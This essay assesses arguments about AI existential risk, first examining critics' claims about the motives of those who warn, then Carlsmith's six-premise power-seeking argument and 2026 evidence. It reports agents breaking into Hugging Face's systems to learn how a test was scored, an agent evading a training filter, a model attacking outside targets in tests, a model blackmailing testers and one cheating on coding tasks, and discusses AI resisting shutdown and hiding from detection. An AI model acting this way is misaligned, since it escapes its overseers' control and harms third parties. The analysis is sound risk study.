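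## What do the motives of people who warn about AI show?

Critics who compare warnings about AI with religious prophecies usually have a theory about why people believe the warnings. Other critics think the people giving the warnings want to make money or are following an ideology. Each theory may be right about some people, and similar theories exist about people who call AI safe.

### A religion for engineers

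Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer, argued for the religious explanation in a talk in Zagreb, Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016). Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) recommended the talk ten years later.

Cegłowski thinks that fear of a superintelligent machine gives atheists the comforts of faith. They imagine building a God rather than believing in one first. The machine they imagine knows everything, can do anything, and is either benevolent or a devil. They feel they have to act at once, and they need money. He also counts four ways their beliefs offer them immortality, from medical nanotechnology to backup copies kept by whoever is running our universe as a simulation.

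Cegłowski uses the religious explanation as a reason to distrust the feeling of being convinced, not as a refutation of the warnings, which he argues against separately. He imagines visitors in robes who come to the door and say that a UFO will arrive in two years. After an hour, their case seems ironclad. But they live in a remote compound and speak in unison, so everything in the listener's experience suggests a cult. Cegłowski calls judging their argument the inside view and judging everything else about them the outside view. He admits that he is easily persuaded, and he cites Scott Alexander's essay on refusing to be convinced.

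The strongest version of this explanation is that the idea of a godlike machine meets a religious need and would spread whether or not such a machine was dangerous. If this were wholly true, the number and passion of the believers would be no evidence either way about the danger, and anyone swayed by them should return to their earlier estimate of it.

An emotional need probably doesn't fully explain what people believe about superintelligence. The prospect of immortality may attract people who expect a friendly superintelligence, but people who warn of extinction expect to die with everyone else. Believing in doom can also be satisfying, because it gives people a mission. If both beliefs meet the need, though, the need doesn't explain why a person holds one rather than the other.

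The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, answered the talk in *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017). MIRI agrees that people should start out more doubtful of an idea that looks crankish. But many people have wrongly believed that they could fly, and anyone who bet against the Wright brothers for that reason, without looking at the engineering, would have lost. Religion and medicine both promise to heal the sick, and people have to look at the arguments and the results to tell which one does. MIRI wants objections that work better against false claims than against true ones, but "you are a clown" works equally well against a clown who says that 2 + 2 = 4 and one who says that 2 + 2 = 5.

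MIRI is too suspicious of the outside view, though. It imagines someone dismissing the crop scientist Norman Borlaug if he had predicted that he would save a billion lives. Dismissing him would have been a mistake, but nearly everyone else who makes such a prediction is wrong. The outside view therefore gives a sensible prior, though it isn't enough to distinguish Borlaug from the rest. MIRI also appeals to the outside view itself when it names about ten well-known computer scientists to show that its side looks respectable.

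Cegłowski begins his talk with a frightening claim that people settled by examining it. Before the first atomic test in 1945, someone at Los Alamos asked whether the explosion could set the atmosphere on fire. The physicists calculated that there was a satisfactory margin of safety. Cegłowski says they could trust the result because they understood nuclear reactions fairly well, whereas nobody understands minds. Our ignorance about minds is a good reason to doubt anyone who claims to have calculated the danger from AI, but it doesn't show that the danger is small.

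An undergraduate in philosophy and religious studies makes a more careful comparison in *The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims*. The student is 95 percent sure that predictions of an AI apocalypse parallel religious ones and that this should lower their credibility at least somewhat, but is unsure by how much. The student argues that people who predict the end of the world should have to show how their prediction differs from all the failed ones and why that makes it credible. Evangelicals who rely on the Bible can't do this, but climate scientists can. An assessment of 17 climate models published between 1970 and 2000 found that all correctly projected warming and that 10 matched the observed rate.

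The student groups AI researchers with the evangelicals because people in their field have so often promised too much. A 1973 British report described widespread disappointment among researchers after 25 years of work, and a Japanese project that received $850 million ended in 1992 without meeting its goals.

This record of failed predictions is a track record, which Goldman thought might be a novice's best evidence, and it counts just as much whether or not apocalyptic ideas influenced AI researchers. However, the failed predictions were about how soon AI would become capable, not about what capable AI would do to people. AI systems have since proved theorems that mathematicians could not, so some of what was promised did happen, but late. Anyone alive to check past predictions of human extinction will find that they all failed, however great the danger was.

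### Baptists and bootleggers

In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applies to AI a distinction that economists who study reform movements draw between Baptists and bootleggers. When the United States banned alcohol in the 1920s, Baptists and other devout Christians supported the ban because they thought drinking did terrible harm, and bootleggers profited from it because it removed their legal competitors. Andreessen thinks AI's Baptists sincerely expect a disaster, and its bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation kept startups out of the market.

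Andreessen thinks the bootleggers usually win. After the 2008 financial crisis, reformers wanted to break up the banks that were too big to fail. According to him, the big banks took over the reform and are now much larger.

Andreessen's example shows how little we can learn about a danger from the motives of the people who warn about it. The financial crisis had happened, whoever profited from the law that followed. He accepts this, writing that bootleggers use the Baptists as cover "even when the Baptists are right," and that impugning people's motives isn't enough.

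He then argues that AI is not alive, so it has no goals and won't decide to kill anyone, and that the people who say it might offer no testable hypothesis. He questions their motives only after this. He suggests that some people who build AI talk about its dangers to make their work sound important, that safety experts are "paid to be doomers," and that concern about AI risk has become a cult. To support the last charge, he copies Wikipedia's definition of millenarianism, the belief that a great transformation of society is coming, and inserts AI terms in brackets.

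This method proves too much, because with a few words added in brackets, much of the definition would fit Andreessen too. He expects AI to transform society, help cure all diseases and make interstellar travel possible, and he calls developing it a moral obligation.

The writer Alan Jacobs sees no plausible way for AI to kill everyone, but in his marginal notes on Andreessen's essay he complained that shouting about cults doesn't answer the question. *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*, published by Point Nine, a venture capital firm like Andreessen's, complains similarly that he psychoanalyses people instead of addressing the issue. Both complaints are slightly unfair, because Andreessen does offer a very short argument about the issue.

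### Sacks and Anthropic

In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, shared an essay about AI. *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target* (Lee, 2025) reports that Clark described himself as "deeply afraid" of where the technology was heading. 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* quotes him calling AI a "real and mysterious creature" that people have made and must find a way to tame.

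David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's chief adviser on AI, responded that Anthropic was pursuing "regulatory capture," meaning control of the rules meant to restrain it. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that he also blamed the company for a frenzy of state regulation that he said was damaging startups. Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, rejected the charge, and the investor Reid Hoffman sided with him (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

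Freedom Bunker's admiring article *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes what Sacks said on a podcast in May 2025. He thought it legitimate to worry that AI might grow beyond human control, but he said that Anthropic was hyping such worries far beyond the evidence, and he suspected an agenda. Whether Anthropic has an agenda matters to people who rely on its word, but anyone else can examine the evidence directly.

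The quarrel grew in 2026. In July, Sacks accused Anthropic of trying to suppress competition from models that anyone can download and modify, according to *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (ChinaTechNews, 2026). In September, Amodei published an essay asking the leading AI companies to slow down together, let outside evaluators work in their offices and accept compulsory audits. *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports that Sacks told the companies to slow down without asking Washington for anything. He wanted the law to make companies pay for the harm their products cause rather than have the government approve models in advance, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026).

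Townhall's opinion column *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) gives the fullest version of the commercial explanation. The columnist argues that an audit costs a large company and a small one roughly the same. In an invented example, a $20 million audit would take 0.1 percent of the revenue of a company that earns $20 billion, but half the revenue of one that earns $40 million. The cost of liability, however, grows with what a product does, so it would fall mainly on companies like Anthropic. The columnist notes that Amodei's essay doesn't mention this cost.

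Suppose all of this is true, and Anthropic would issue the same warnings whether or not AI was dangerous. Its warnings would then be no evidence either way. The motive would be more relevant to judging the proposed rules. Ruth's commission is a reason to check whether the water contains lead, but a stronger reason to ask whether a filter is the right remedy, since replacing the pipes might work better. Similarly, someone who is sure that AI is dangerous should still ask who would profit from a particular law.

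The commercial explanation also weakens the popular argument that AI must be dangerous if even the people who build it are afraid. That argument sounds convincing because companies usually praise their products. Suppose, with invented figures, that a landlord who wants to keep his tenants admits to lead in 10 percent of the houses that have it and wrongly reports it in 0.5 percent of those that don't. His admission has a likelihood ratio of 20 and would raise a tenant's estimate of the chance of lead from 10 percent to about 69 percent. Now suppose he wants the tenants to leave so that he can sell, and reports lead in 60 percent of the houses that have it and 50 percent of those that don't. The ratio is then 1.2, and the same tenant's estimate rises only to about 12 percent. Sacks and Anthropic in effect disagree about which of these two cases Anthropic's warnings resemble.

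The rules Amodei wants could well help his company, but frightening the public could also hurt it. The Townhall columnist cites a CNBC report that Anthropic's filing for its planned share sale would list a backlash against AI as a risk to investors. A wish to burden startups can at most explain why a company repeats the warnings. It can't explain where they came from, since Cegłowski was already mocking them in 2016, before Anthropic existed.

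### The TESCREAL bundle

In a 2024 paper, *The TESCREAL bundle*, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres trace seven overlapping ideologies back to twentieth-century eugenics. TESCREAL is an acronym for these movements, which include transhumanism, which aims to improve human beings through technology, and longtermism, which gives great moral weight to people who may live in the distant future. Gebru and Torres think the bundle explains why so many people treat building artificial general intelligence, a machine at least as capable as humans at almost everything, as a goal that nobody needs to defend. In their view, talk of making this machine safe helps companies avoid responsibility for the harm they already do.

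The security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders take a milder view in their 2023 essay *AI Risks*, published on Schneier on Security. They argue that some wealthy people in technology worry so much about the far future that they neglect present harms, such as racist policing and sexist hiring systems. They borrow the historian David Brock's term for fears about the far future, "wishful worries," meaning problems that it would be nice to have.

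Valuing future lives doesn't make a danger from AI any more or less likely. If everyone who warns about AI were a longtermist, that would explain why they give so much attention to a danger even if it is unlikely, because longtermists count trillions of possible future lives among the losses. But a person doesn't have to be a longtermist to worry about something that may happen soon. A reader named Medo made this point in a comment on Schneier and Sanders's essay, saying that many people had come to expect AI to match humans within ten years.

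Gebru and Torres use the ideology to explain both the people rushing to build artificial general intelligence and the people who fear it. Since both groups are supposed to share the ideology, it can't explain why they disagree. Gebru and Torres also argue, separately from any claim about ideology, that engineers can't properly test a system for safety if it has no defined purpose. If they are right, that is a reason to worry about such systems rather than dismiss the people who do.

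*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) gives some evidence that the two sides are divided mainly by forecasts and beliefs about causes, rather than by values. The researchers used language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast had said about AI into conclusions and premises. The guests drew 209 conclusions about whether AI threatens human existence, of which 106 were pessimistic and 87 optimistic. For example, the computer scientist Yann LeCun thinks the danger is overstated, while his fellow computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks nobody can control a superintelligence permanently. Both treat extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do today, but they disagree about how fast it will improve and whether people could recover from a failure.

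These are only the reasons the guests gave in public, and Koçak and colleagues make no claim about why they believed what they did. The guests left 42.5 percent of their value judgments unstated, more than any other kind of premise, so the language models had to infer them. An ideology that everyone took for granted might not show up clearly in such a study.

### Who gains from reassurance?

People who play the danger down have motives too. Andreessen's firm invests in technology companies and, according to the newsletter Disconnect, was one of the biggest promoters of cryptocurrency before Andreessen announced that AI would save the world. Sacks is also a venture capitalist. Companies that might face regulation have a reason to call it unnecessary. Schneier and Sanders report that large American companies asked European lawmakers to exempt their general-purpose AI from the strictest rules.

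Governments that are competing over AI have a reason to hope it is safe. In September 2026 Sacks said that China would "race ahead" if American companies paused all development, according to Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'*. This may be a good argument against pausing, but it isn't evidence that AI is safe. People who consider a pause unacceptable may find it easier to believe that it is unnecessary.

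In the CBS News interview that Asianet reported, Sacks said "I think this is becoming a panic," which *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (CBS News, 2026) also quotes. He added that political actors have an incentive to amplify fears of AI during an election season. They do, but an election also gives the party in power an incentive to calm people down.

If profit or national rivalry completely explained the reassurances, they too would be no evidence either way. But explanations by motive can be stretched to fit conflicting statements, much as the taxi driver could explain any election with his theory about Rhodes Scholars. In a clip that circulated in December 2026, which Freedom Bunker quotes, Sacks says his biggest worry is that a company will train a superintelligence to consider itself a new species, free to reject human instructions. This is surprising from a man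 whose interests supposedly make him deny the danger, but the company he had in mind was Anthropic, so someone determined to explain him by his motives can say he was attacking an enemy.

### Different people, different motives

Schneier and Sanders sort the people who argue about AI into camps, and they advise readers to work out what drives each of them. The difficulty is that most groups have possible motives on both sides:

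| Group | A motive to warn | A motive to reassure |
|---|---|---|
| Academics | Attention, grants, a sense that their field matters | Pride in their inventions, fear of looking foolish |
| Employees of AI companies | Standing among worried colleagues, a sense of mission | Salary and shares |
| Executives | Rules that burden rivals, a reputation for powerful products | Sales, fewer rules |
| Campaigners | Donations, a cause to live for | Attention for a competing cause |
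| Investors | Protecting companies they already own | Protecting new companies from regulation |
| Politicians | Votes from frightened people | Economic growth, competition with other countries |

One motive can't explain everybody in the middle column. A professor who owns no shares gains nothing from a rule that burdens startups, and an executive who wants such a rule may have no religious longings. A critic who wants to explain away all the warnings needs a separate theory for each group, with evidence for each.

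The groups that warn about AI are not independent sources, because their members read the same books and go to the same conferences, and some of the groups have the same funders. According to the Townhall column, Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz both invested in Anthropic and both fund groups that warn about AI. The columnist takes this as a sign that Anthropic's owners are paying for a campaign to regulate its rivals. But people who were already worried about AI might well fund both a company that promised to be careful and groups that campaign for caution, so the funding doesn't show which explanation is right.

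### Giving something up

Sacrifices are better evidence of what people believe than words are. On 8 September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic because the industry was "gambling with our lives." NDTV reported that he left before his equity vested, so he gave up shares he would have owned if he had stayed.

The Townhall columnist tries to discredit Coxon. Coxon had been at the company for four months at most, and the *Wall Street Journal* published its story 18 minutes before he posted his announcement. The first three accounts to spread the announcement belonged to people whose groups receive money through a fund that directs Tallinn's giving. Coxon had once held a scholarship from Moskovitz's foundation. In a sample of accounts that reposted him, 76 percent were foreign.

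Most of this has little to do with whether Coxon meant it. The timing suggests that he planned his publicity, but sincere people do that too. Being foreign is not evidence of insincerity. The columnist's better points are that Coxon had not been there long, which limits what he could have learned, and that he had ties to people who would admire him for leaving. His post received 165 million views. If he wanted fame or the respect of that circle, he gained something in exchange for his shares.

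A sacrifice is evidence of sincerity to the extent that sincere people are more likely to make it. Suppose, with invented figures, that an AI company has 4,000 employees and 1,000 of them are afraid of what they are building. In a year, 5 percent of the frightened employees publicly resign and give up their shares, and 0.1 percent of the others do the same for fame or some other reason. Then 50 of the 53 people who resign, or about 94 percent, are sincere.

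Companies can also give something up. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks after its agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved a model it planned to release in October because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized limits in tests. Anthropic said it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

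These delays cost money, so they are some evidence that the companies took the failures seriously. But a company whose software has just broken into somebody else's computers may face lawsuits, investigators and nervous customers, which are good reasons to pause even if nobody there expects a catastrophe. Both companies were also preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors might value a short pause that prevented another scandal. The delays are therefore weaker evidence of a belief in catastrophe than Coxon's resignation is.

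In February 2026, Anthropic also dropped a pledge to stop development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, Semafor reported. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A company that didn't believe its own warnings might make this change to protect its revenue, but so might a company that believed them completely and thought that pausing alone would only put less careful rivals ahead. The change is evidence of insincerity only to the extent that a company that doesn't believe its warnings is more likely to make it.

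Sacks made a similar point about Amodei in his CBS interview, saying that it made no sense to run a company building advanced AI while thinking that advanced AI would end humanity. If Ruth kept drinking from her own tap, her neighbours could reasonably wonder whether she believed her warning. But she might have no other water, and Amodei may think that others will build the technology whatever he does. Neither her drinking the water nor his running the company would be much evidence about the danger itself.

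### Sincere people can be wrong

In 1997, 39 members of Heaven's Gate, one of the Californian cults that Andreessen mentions, killed themselves because they expected a spacecraft to collect them. Their belief was false, although nobody doubts that they were sincere and they gave up more for it than any researcher has given up over AI.

How much a sincere person's fear reveals about a danger depends on how much more common such fear is when the danger is real. Suppose that 30 percent of the invented company's employees would be afraid if the danger were real, and 20 percent if it were not. At the same resignation rates as before, about 63 people would resign in the first case and 43 in the second, so a randomly chosen employee is about 1.5 times as likely to resign if the danger is real. Learning that this employee has resigned should raise an estimate of the probability that the danger is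 real from 10 percent to about 14 percent. Even certainty that the employee was sincere could hardly raise it further, because so many employees would be sincerely afraid in either case.

News of a single resignation is weaker evidence than this. Reporters write about someone who resigned, rather than choosing an employee at random and finding out whether he did, and dozens of people would resign from this company whether or not the danger was real. A reader is in the same position as the customer who saw five films of a coin landing heads, and needs to know how many employees there were and how many stayed.

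An employee's fear would count for more if he had seen something outsiders haven't, such as a test in which a model resisted its operators. But then the test would be much better evidence than his resignation, and describing it would be the most useful thing he could do.

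## How do the AI risk claims fare when only the arguments are judged?

The argument that AI could cause a catastrophe has several steps. If an employee describes a test in which a model resisted its operators, that test supports some of the steps but has no bearing on others.

### Six premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, set out the argument in a form that critics use too. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, calls it a leading formulation. In plainer words than Carlsmith's, the premises are:

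1. People become able to build AI systems that do better than the best humans at work that brings power, such as science, strategy and persuasion. The systems plan how to reach goals, and they can work out what power over people would do for those plans.
2. People have strong incentives to build and use such systems.
3. It is much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build systems that would but still look worth using.
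4. Some systems in use do seek power in unintended ways, and they cause damage on the scale of a trillion dollars.
5. People fail to correct this in time, and almost all of humanity permanently loses power to the systems.
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential.

In April 2021 Carlsmith put the chance that all of this happens by 2070 at about 5 percent. By May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10 percent.

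Carlsmith expects machines to seek power because power helps with almost any goal, and his argument doesn't assume that they will hate anyone. A system that runs a factory can't meet its production target if someone switches it off, and it can meet the target more easily with more money and computers. AI safety researchers call this instrumental convergence. Carlsmith says such a system would work against the people who wanted to stop it, unlike contamination from a nuclear accident, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread.

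The conclusion follows from the six premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one of them. But the premises describe only one danger. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) describes another route to extinction, in which people use AI to make biological weapons. That could happen even if AI systems never pursued a goal of their own.

### Multiplying the steps

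The chance that all six premises are true is the chance of the first, times the chance of the second if the first is true, and so on. Someone who gives each premise an 80 percent chance if the earlier ones are true should put the conclusion at 0.8⁶, or about 26 percent.

| Chance given to each of the six steps | Chance that all six are true |
|---|---|
| 95 percent | about 74 percent |
| 90 percent | about 53 percent |
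| 80 percent | about 26 percent |
| 50 percent | about 1.6 percent |
| 30 percent | about 0.07 percent |

Two people who differ moderately about each step can therefore differ enormously about the conclusion. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists experts' guesses at the chance of catastrophe, from 0 percent (Yann LeCun) through about 50 percent (Geoffrey Hinton) to almost 100 percent (Yudkowsky and Roman Yampolskiy). To reach 99 percent by this argument alone, a person must be about 99.8 percent sure of every step. Carlsmith gave his six steps 65, 80, 40, 65, 40 and 95 percent, so he was least sure that safe systems are much harder to build and that people would fail to correct the dangerous ones.

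Yudkowsky thinks this kind of calculation misleads people. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to become the Republican candidate for president, and put his chance at 2 percent, roughly the product of six 50 percent chances. Trump won the nomination. In *The Multiple-Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky uses Silver's forecast as an example of how to get a small probability for almost anything by splitting it into stages and multiplying. Trump's win is weak evidence against Silver's forecast, since things with a 2 percent chance do happen, but the method has two faults.

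Multiplying the probabilities of the steps in an argument can give the wrong answer if people forget that each probability should assume the earlier steps have happened. A candidate who has passed three stages of selection is probably stronger than anyone thought, so his chance of passing the fourth should go up. Similarly, suppose the AI risk steps about building safe systems, about damage and about failing to correct it all depend on whether AI is hard to control, which has a 50 percent chance of being true. If it is hard, each step has a 90 percent chance, and if it is easy, each has a 10 percent chance. Each step then looks 50 percent likely on its own, and multiplying the three gives 12.5 percent. The right answer is half of 0.9³ plus half of 0.1³, or 36.5 percent.

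Carlsmith's wording avoids this mistake, because each of his premises assumes that the earlier ones are true. Thorstad restates the premises without that condition. This makes them easier to discuss one at a time, but multiplying their probabilities is then valid only if the premises are independent.

The other fault is that an event can happen by a route that isn't on the list. But *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes how adding up routes can overstate the risk. If someone imagines ten independent routes to disaster and gives each a modest-sounding 10 percent, the chance of at least one is 65 percent. If the right figure for each is 1 percent, the total is about 10 percent. People can therefore get the number they want by listing more routes to raise it or more steps to lower it.

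So the final figure deserves little trust. The list of steps is still useful, because with it, people who disagree have to say which step they dispute.

### Three popular objections

Swoboda and colleagues took three arguments from newspapers, interviews and blogs against worrying about extinction, and rewrote each as premises and a conclusion. They thought it mattered little who had made the arguments.

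According to the Distraction Argument, talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and invasions of privacy. Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence for this. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains that more simply than talk of extinction does. In 2024 the governor of California signed several bills about present problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one about catastrophic risk, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the argument were right.

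The evidence that talk of extinction doesn't distract people is a handful of well-known cases, so such talk may still distract some. But whether it does is a question about how the press and parliaments behave, and all six premises could be true even if it distracted everyone completely.

According to the Argument from Human Frailty, AI is dangerous only in combination with human carelessness, greed or malice, so people should work on those failings and needn't spend much on studying how machines might take over. Swoboda and colleagues reply that several careful researchers working separately could together produce something dangerous without any of them doing anything wrong. A defender can answer that failing to talk to one another is a human failing too, but then every harm from any technology comes from human failings, and the argument gives no guidance. Even when a dam bursts because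 somebody made a mistake, engineers still have to study how dams burst. This argument doesn't challenge the six premises either, because it assumes that AI could pose an existential risk and is only about how to prevent it.

The Checkpoints for Intervention Argument does challenge the premise about correcting the problem in time. Its supporters say that people have many chances to stop. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about a doomsday computer is "don't build one." Others add that a superintelligent machine would depend on people for chips and electricity until the whole economy was automated. In 2016 former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt asked whether people wouldn't notice a machine trying to exterminate them and turn it off. By 2023 he was warning of an existential risk, though mainly from misuse.

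Swoboda and colleagues think the checkpoints would be worthless once a superintelligence existed, since it could break into computers, persuade people to help it and hide copies of itself. That is plausible, but largely because they define superintelligence as greatly exceeding people at almost everything. Carlsmith is more careful, pointing out that a system can be better than people at some things without being able to do anything it likes. It might need laboratories and factories, which are hard to hide, and its opponents would have AI systems of their own. He doesn't think such a system would be certain to win.

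People could also stop before building a superintelligence. Swoboda and colleagues find this more promising, but it would require people to recognize the danger and agree to stop, and no leading AI company joined the six-month pause that an open letter called for in 2023. The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 are some evidence that people can stop in this way, although each company paused only part of its work.

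The open letter came from the Future of Life Institute, where Uuk works, so readers may fairly ask whether he and his colleagues chose easy opponents. They say they picked the arguments they believed most popular, and popular arguments are often not the best ones. The objection that the case for catastrophe can't be tested is harder to answer.

### Does the theory predict anything?

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, three founders of the AI company Mechanize make this objection to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares. The book's central claim, a strong version of the premise about unintended goals, is that present training methods produce systems with alien preferences, which will almost certainly conflict with ours. The founders reply that a theory about present methods should predict something about present systems. They accuse Yudkowsky and Soares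 of treating unfriendly behaviour as confirmation but friendly behaviour as uninformative, because companies train their models to seem friendly. In the founders' analogy, a coworker who brings in home-made cookies might be planning to poison the office, but nobody believes this without specific evidence.

Part of the complaint follows from Bayes' rule. Suppose a certain kind of misbehaviour appears in 60 percent of tests if the theory is right and 30 percent if it is wrong. Finding the misbehaviour in a test gives a likelihood ratio of 2, which supports the theory. Not finding it gives a ratio of 40 / 70, or about 0.57, which counts against the theory. Anyone who counts the tests that find misbehaviour must therefore also count the tests that don't. Likewise, if the founders treat millions of harmless conversations as evidence for their side, they must treat harmful incidents as evidence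 against it.

In *Mechanize Work's essay on unfalsifiable doom*, S.K. answers the founders almost paragraph by paragraph. One reply is that no existing system could survive without people or take over from them, so a system with hostile goals would gain nothing by acting on those goals yet. Both theories therefore predict friendly behaviour now, and such behaviour is no evidence either way. The reply is consistent, but it makes the theory that AI systems have hostile goals harder to test, which was the founders' point.

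The two sides also disagree about what known AI misbehaviour means. Yudkowsky and Soares list six examples, including an Anthropic model that resorted to blackmail in a test, another that regularly cheated on programming tasks, and the chatbot Grok, which praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler." The founders answer that all of this behaviour is rare, and human rather than alien. S.K. replies that human drives would be little comfort, given what the Nazis did, and that nobody had tried to trick Grok. An employee had only told it not to avoid politically incorrect claims.

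The founders have found a weakness in the book here, but not in Carlsmith's argument, because his premise is about unintended behaviour and a system with an ordinary human desire for power would satisfy it.

A reader of *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* on the Effective Altruism Forum gave an example from 1998, in which researchers trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a target. They rewarded it for riding towards the target but forgot to punish it for riding away, so it rode in circles and kept collecting the reward. The reader argued that Yudkowsky deserves no credit for predicting such failures, because researchers knew about them before he wrote on the subject. That may be fair, but the example is evidence that training can produce unintended behaviour, whoever noticed it first. It isn't evidence that such behaviour includes seeking power. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential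 Risk from AI* (2023) rightly treats unintended goals and power-seeking as separate claims.

Yudkowsky and Soares also rely on a comparison with evolution. Natural selection favored ancestors who left descendants, yet people ended up with a taste for ice cream. The founders think this is a bad analogy because evolution can change only the genes, which hold very little of what a brain contains. Engineers train a model by gradient descent, repeatedly adjusting all the numbers inside it to reduce its errors. One reader objected that being able to adjust every number isn't the same as controlling the result, since engineers still choose a fairly simple measure of error and see what comes out. The comparison makes a mismatch between training and goals easy to imagine, but we can't tell from either version how large the mismatch will be.

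The most important disagreement is about whether there will be time to fix AI's faults. The founders argue that engineers made cars and planes safer by using them, finding faults and fixing them, and that OpenAI did the same between GPT-1 and GPT-5. Yudkowsky and Soares think this will fail for a superintelligence, because there will be no chance to fix anything after the first serious fault. The founders answer that there are many levels of power between powerless and all-powerful. Microsoft, for example, would be hard to shut down but can't conquer the world.

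Carlsmith gives a reason why that stretch might teach people less than the founders expect. An AI system that understands what it could gain from power may also understand what it could lose by getting caught. Systems might develop both kinds of understanding at almost the same time, and then the period in which they misbehave openly would be short, even if their other abilities improved slowly.

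In *Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks*, the writer agrees with the founders that a theory needs evidential support and is wary of assigning a high probability to catastrophe, but isn't much less worried as a result. This position seems right, because a moderate estimate can come from ignorance, but near-certainty that catastrophe will or won't happen needs a theory that has passed some tests. One of the founders' supporters on the forum put the chance that a single AI agent or person will dominate all others within ten years below 0.001 percent, but admitted that this was just a guess.

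### What AI systems have done

The founders published their essay in November 2025. AI systems have since done several things that bear on the premises, in both directions.

Some of the evidence about ability comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems and measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person. In METR's tests, GPT-4, released in March 2023, could complete half of the tasks that take a person three and a half minutes. For Claude Mythos Preview, which METR evaluated in March 2026, the figure was at least 16 hours, though METR warns that its present tasks can't reliably measure beyond that. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the questions behind unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had written the original papers rejected both results. AI systems that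 can complete tasks that take a person many hours, but can't yet be trusted to do good research, are getting closer to satisfying the first premise but don't satisfy it yet.

Few people dispute the premise about incentives. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion in capital spending for 2026, according to Tom's Hardware.

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 bears on three premises. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills and had meant to keep about 1,200 of them isolated. METR investigated and reported in August that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents attacked mainly to find out how the test was scored.

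This supports the premise about unintended goals, because OpenAI wanted the agents to pass the test honestly. It supports the premise about seeking power less strongly. The agents took control of computers that weren't theirs, but apparently only to get a better score, much as the bicycle program rode in circles to collect its reward. Nothing in METR's account suggests that they sought lasting control, and the damage was far less than a trillion dollars.

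The same incident is evidence both for and against the premise about correction. People did find out and contain the agents, but OpenAI didn't discover until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried out the attack, which ran from 11 to 13 July. In September another agent got past a filter during training and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI stopped that training run and shelved its planned October model before release.

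The UK AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. The Next Web reported in September that in 29.2 percent of runs the model attacked targets outside its assignment by tampering with software that others would install. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did this in 6.3 percent of runs. The increase is worrying for anyone who hoped that more capable models would behave better. However, every attack took place in a simulation with OpenAI's safeguards against hacking switched off, so the figures don't show how often the released version would do this.

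Carlsmith expected that people would see failures like these and respond. He compares two precedents. After several nuclear accidents, countries such as the United States built far less nuclear power. But global warming is still getting worse, even though scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to agree about the warming in the 1980s. Tests of AI systems can't settle which precedent AI will follow, because that depends on governments and companies as much as on machines.

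Evidence about one premise changes the probability of the conclusion less than people may expect. Suppose somebody accepts Carlsmith's original figures, including 40 percent for the premise that safe systems are much harder to build. Suppose also that the events of 2026 were twice as likely if that premise is true as if it is false. The probability of the premise then rises from 40 to about 57 percent and, if nothing else changes, the probability of catastrophe rises from about 5 to about 7 percent.

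### Do people who study the arguments come to agree?

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports on a survey emailed to 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a leading machine-learning conference. About 10 percent replied. The 111 respondents fell roughly into two camps, one that saw AI as a tool people can control and one that saw it as an agent they may not be able to control. Seventy-seven percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43 percent agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so some agreed with both.

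Many of the experts did not know the arguments. Sixty-three percent had never heard of instrumental convergence or had heard only the name. Those who knew the safety literature were more worried. For example, 15 percent of those familiar with "scalable oversight," the problem of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, thought that people can always just turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41 percent of the rest.

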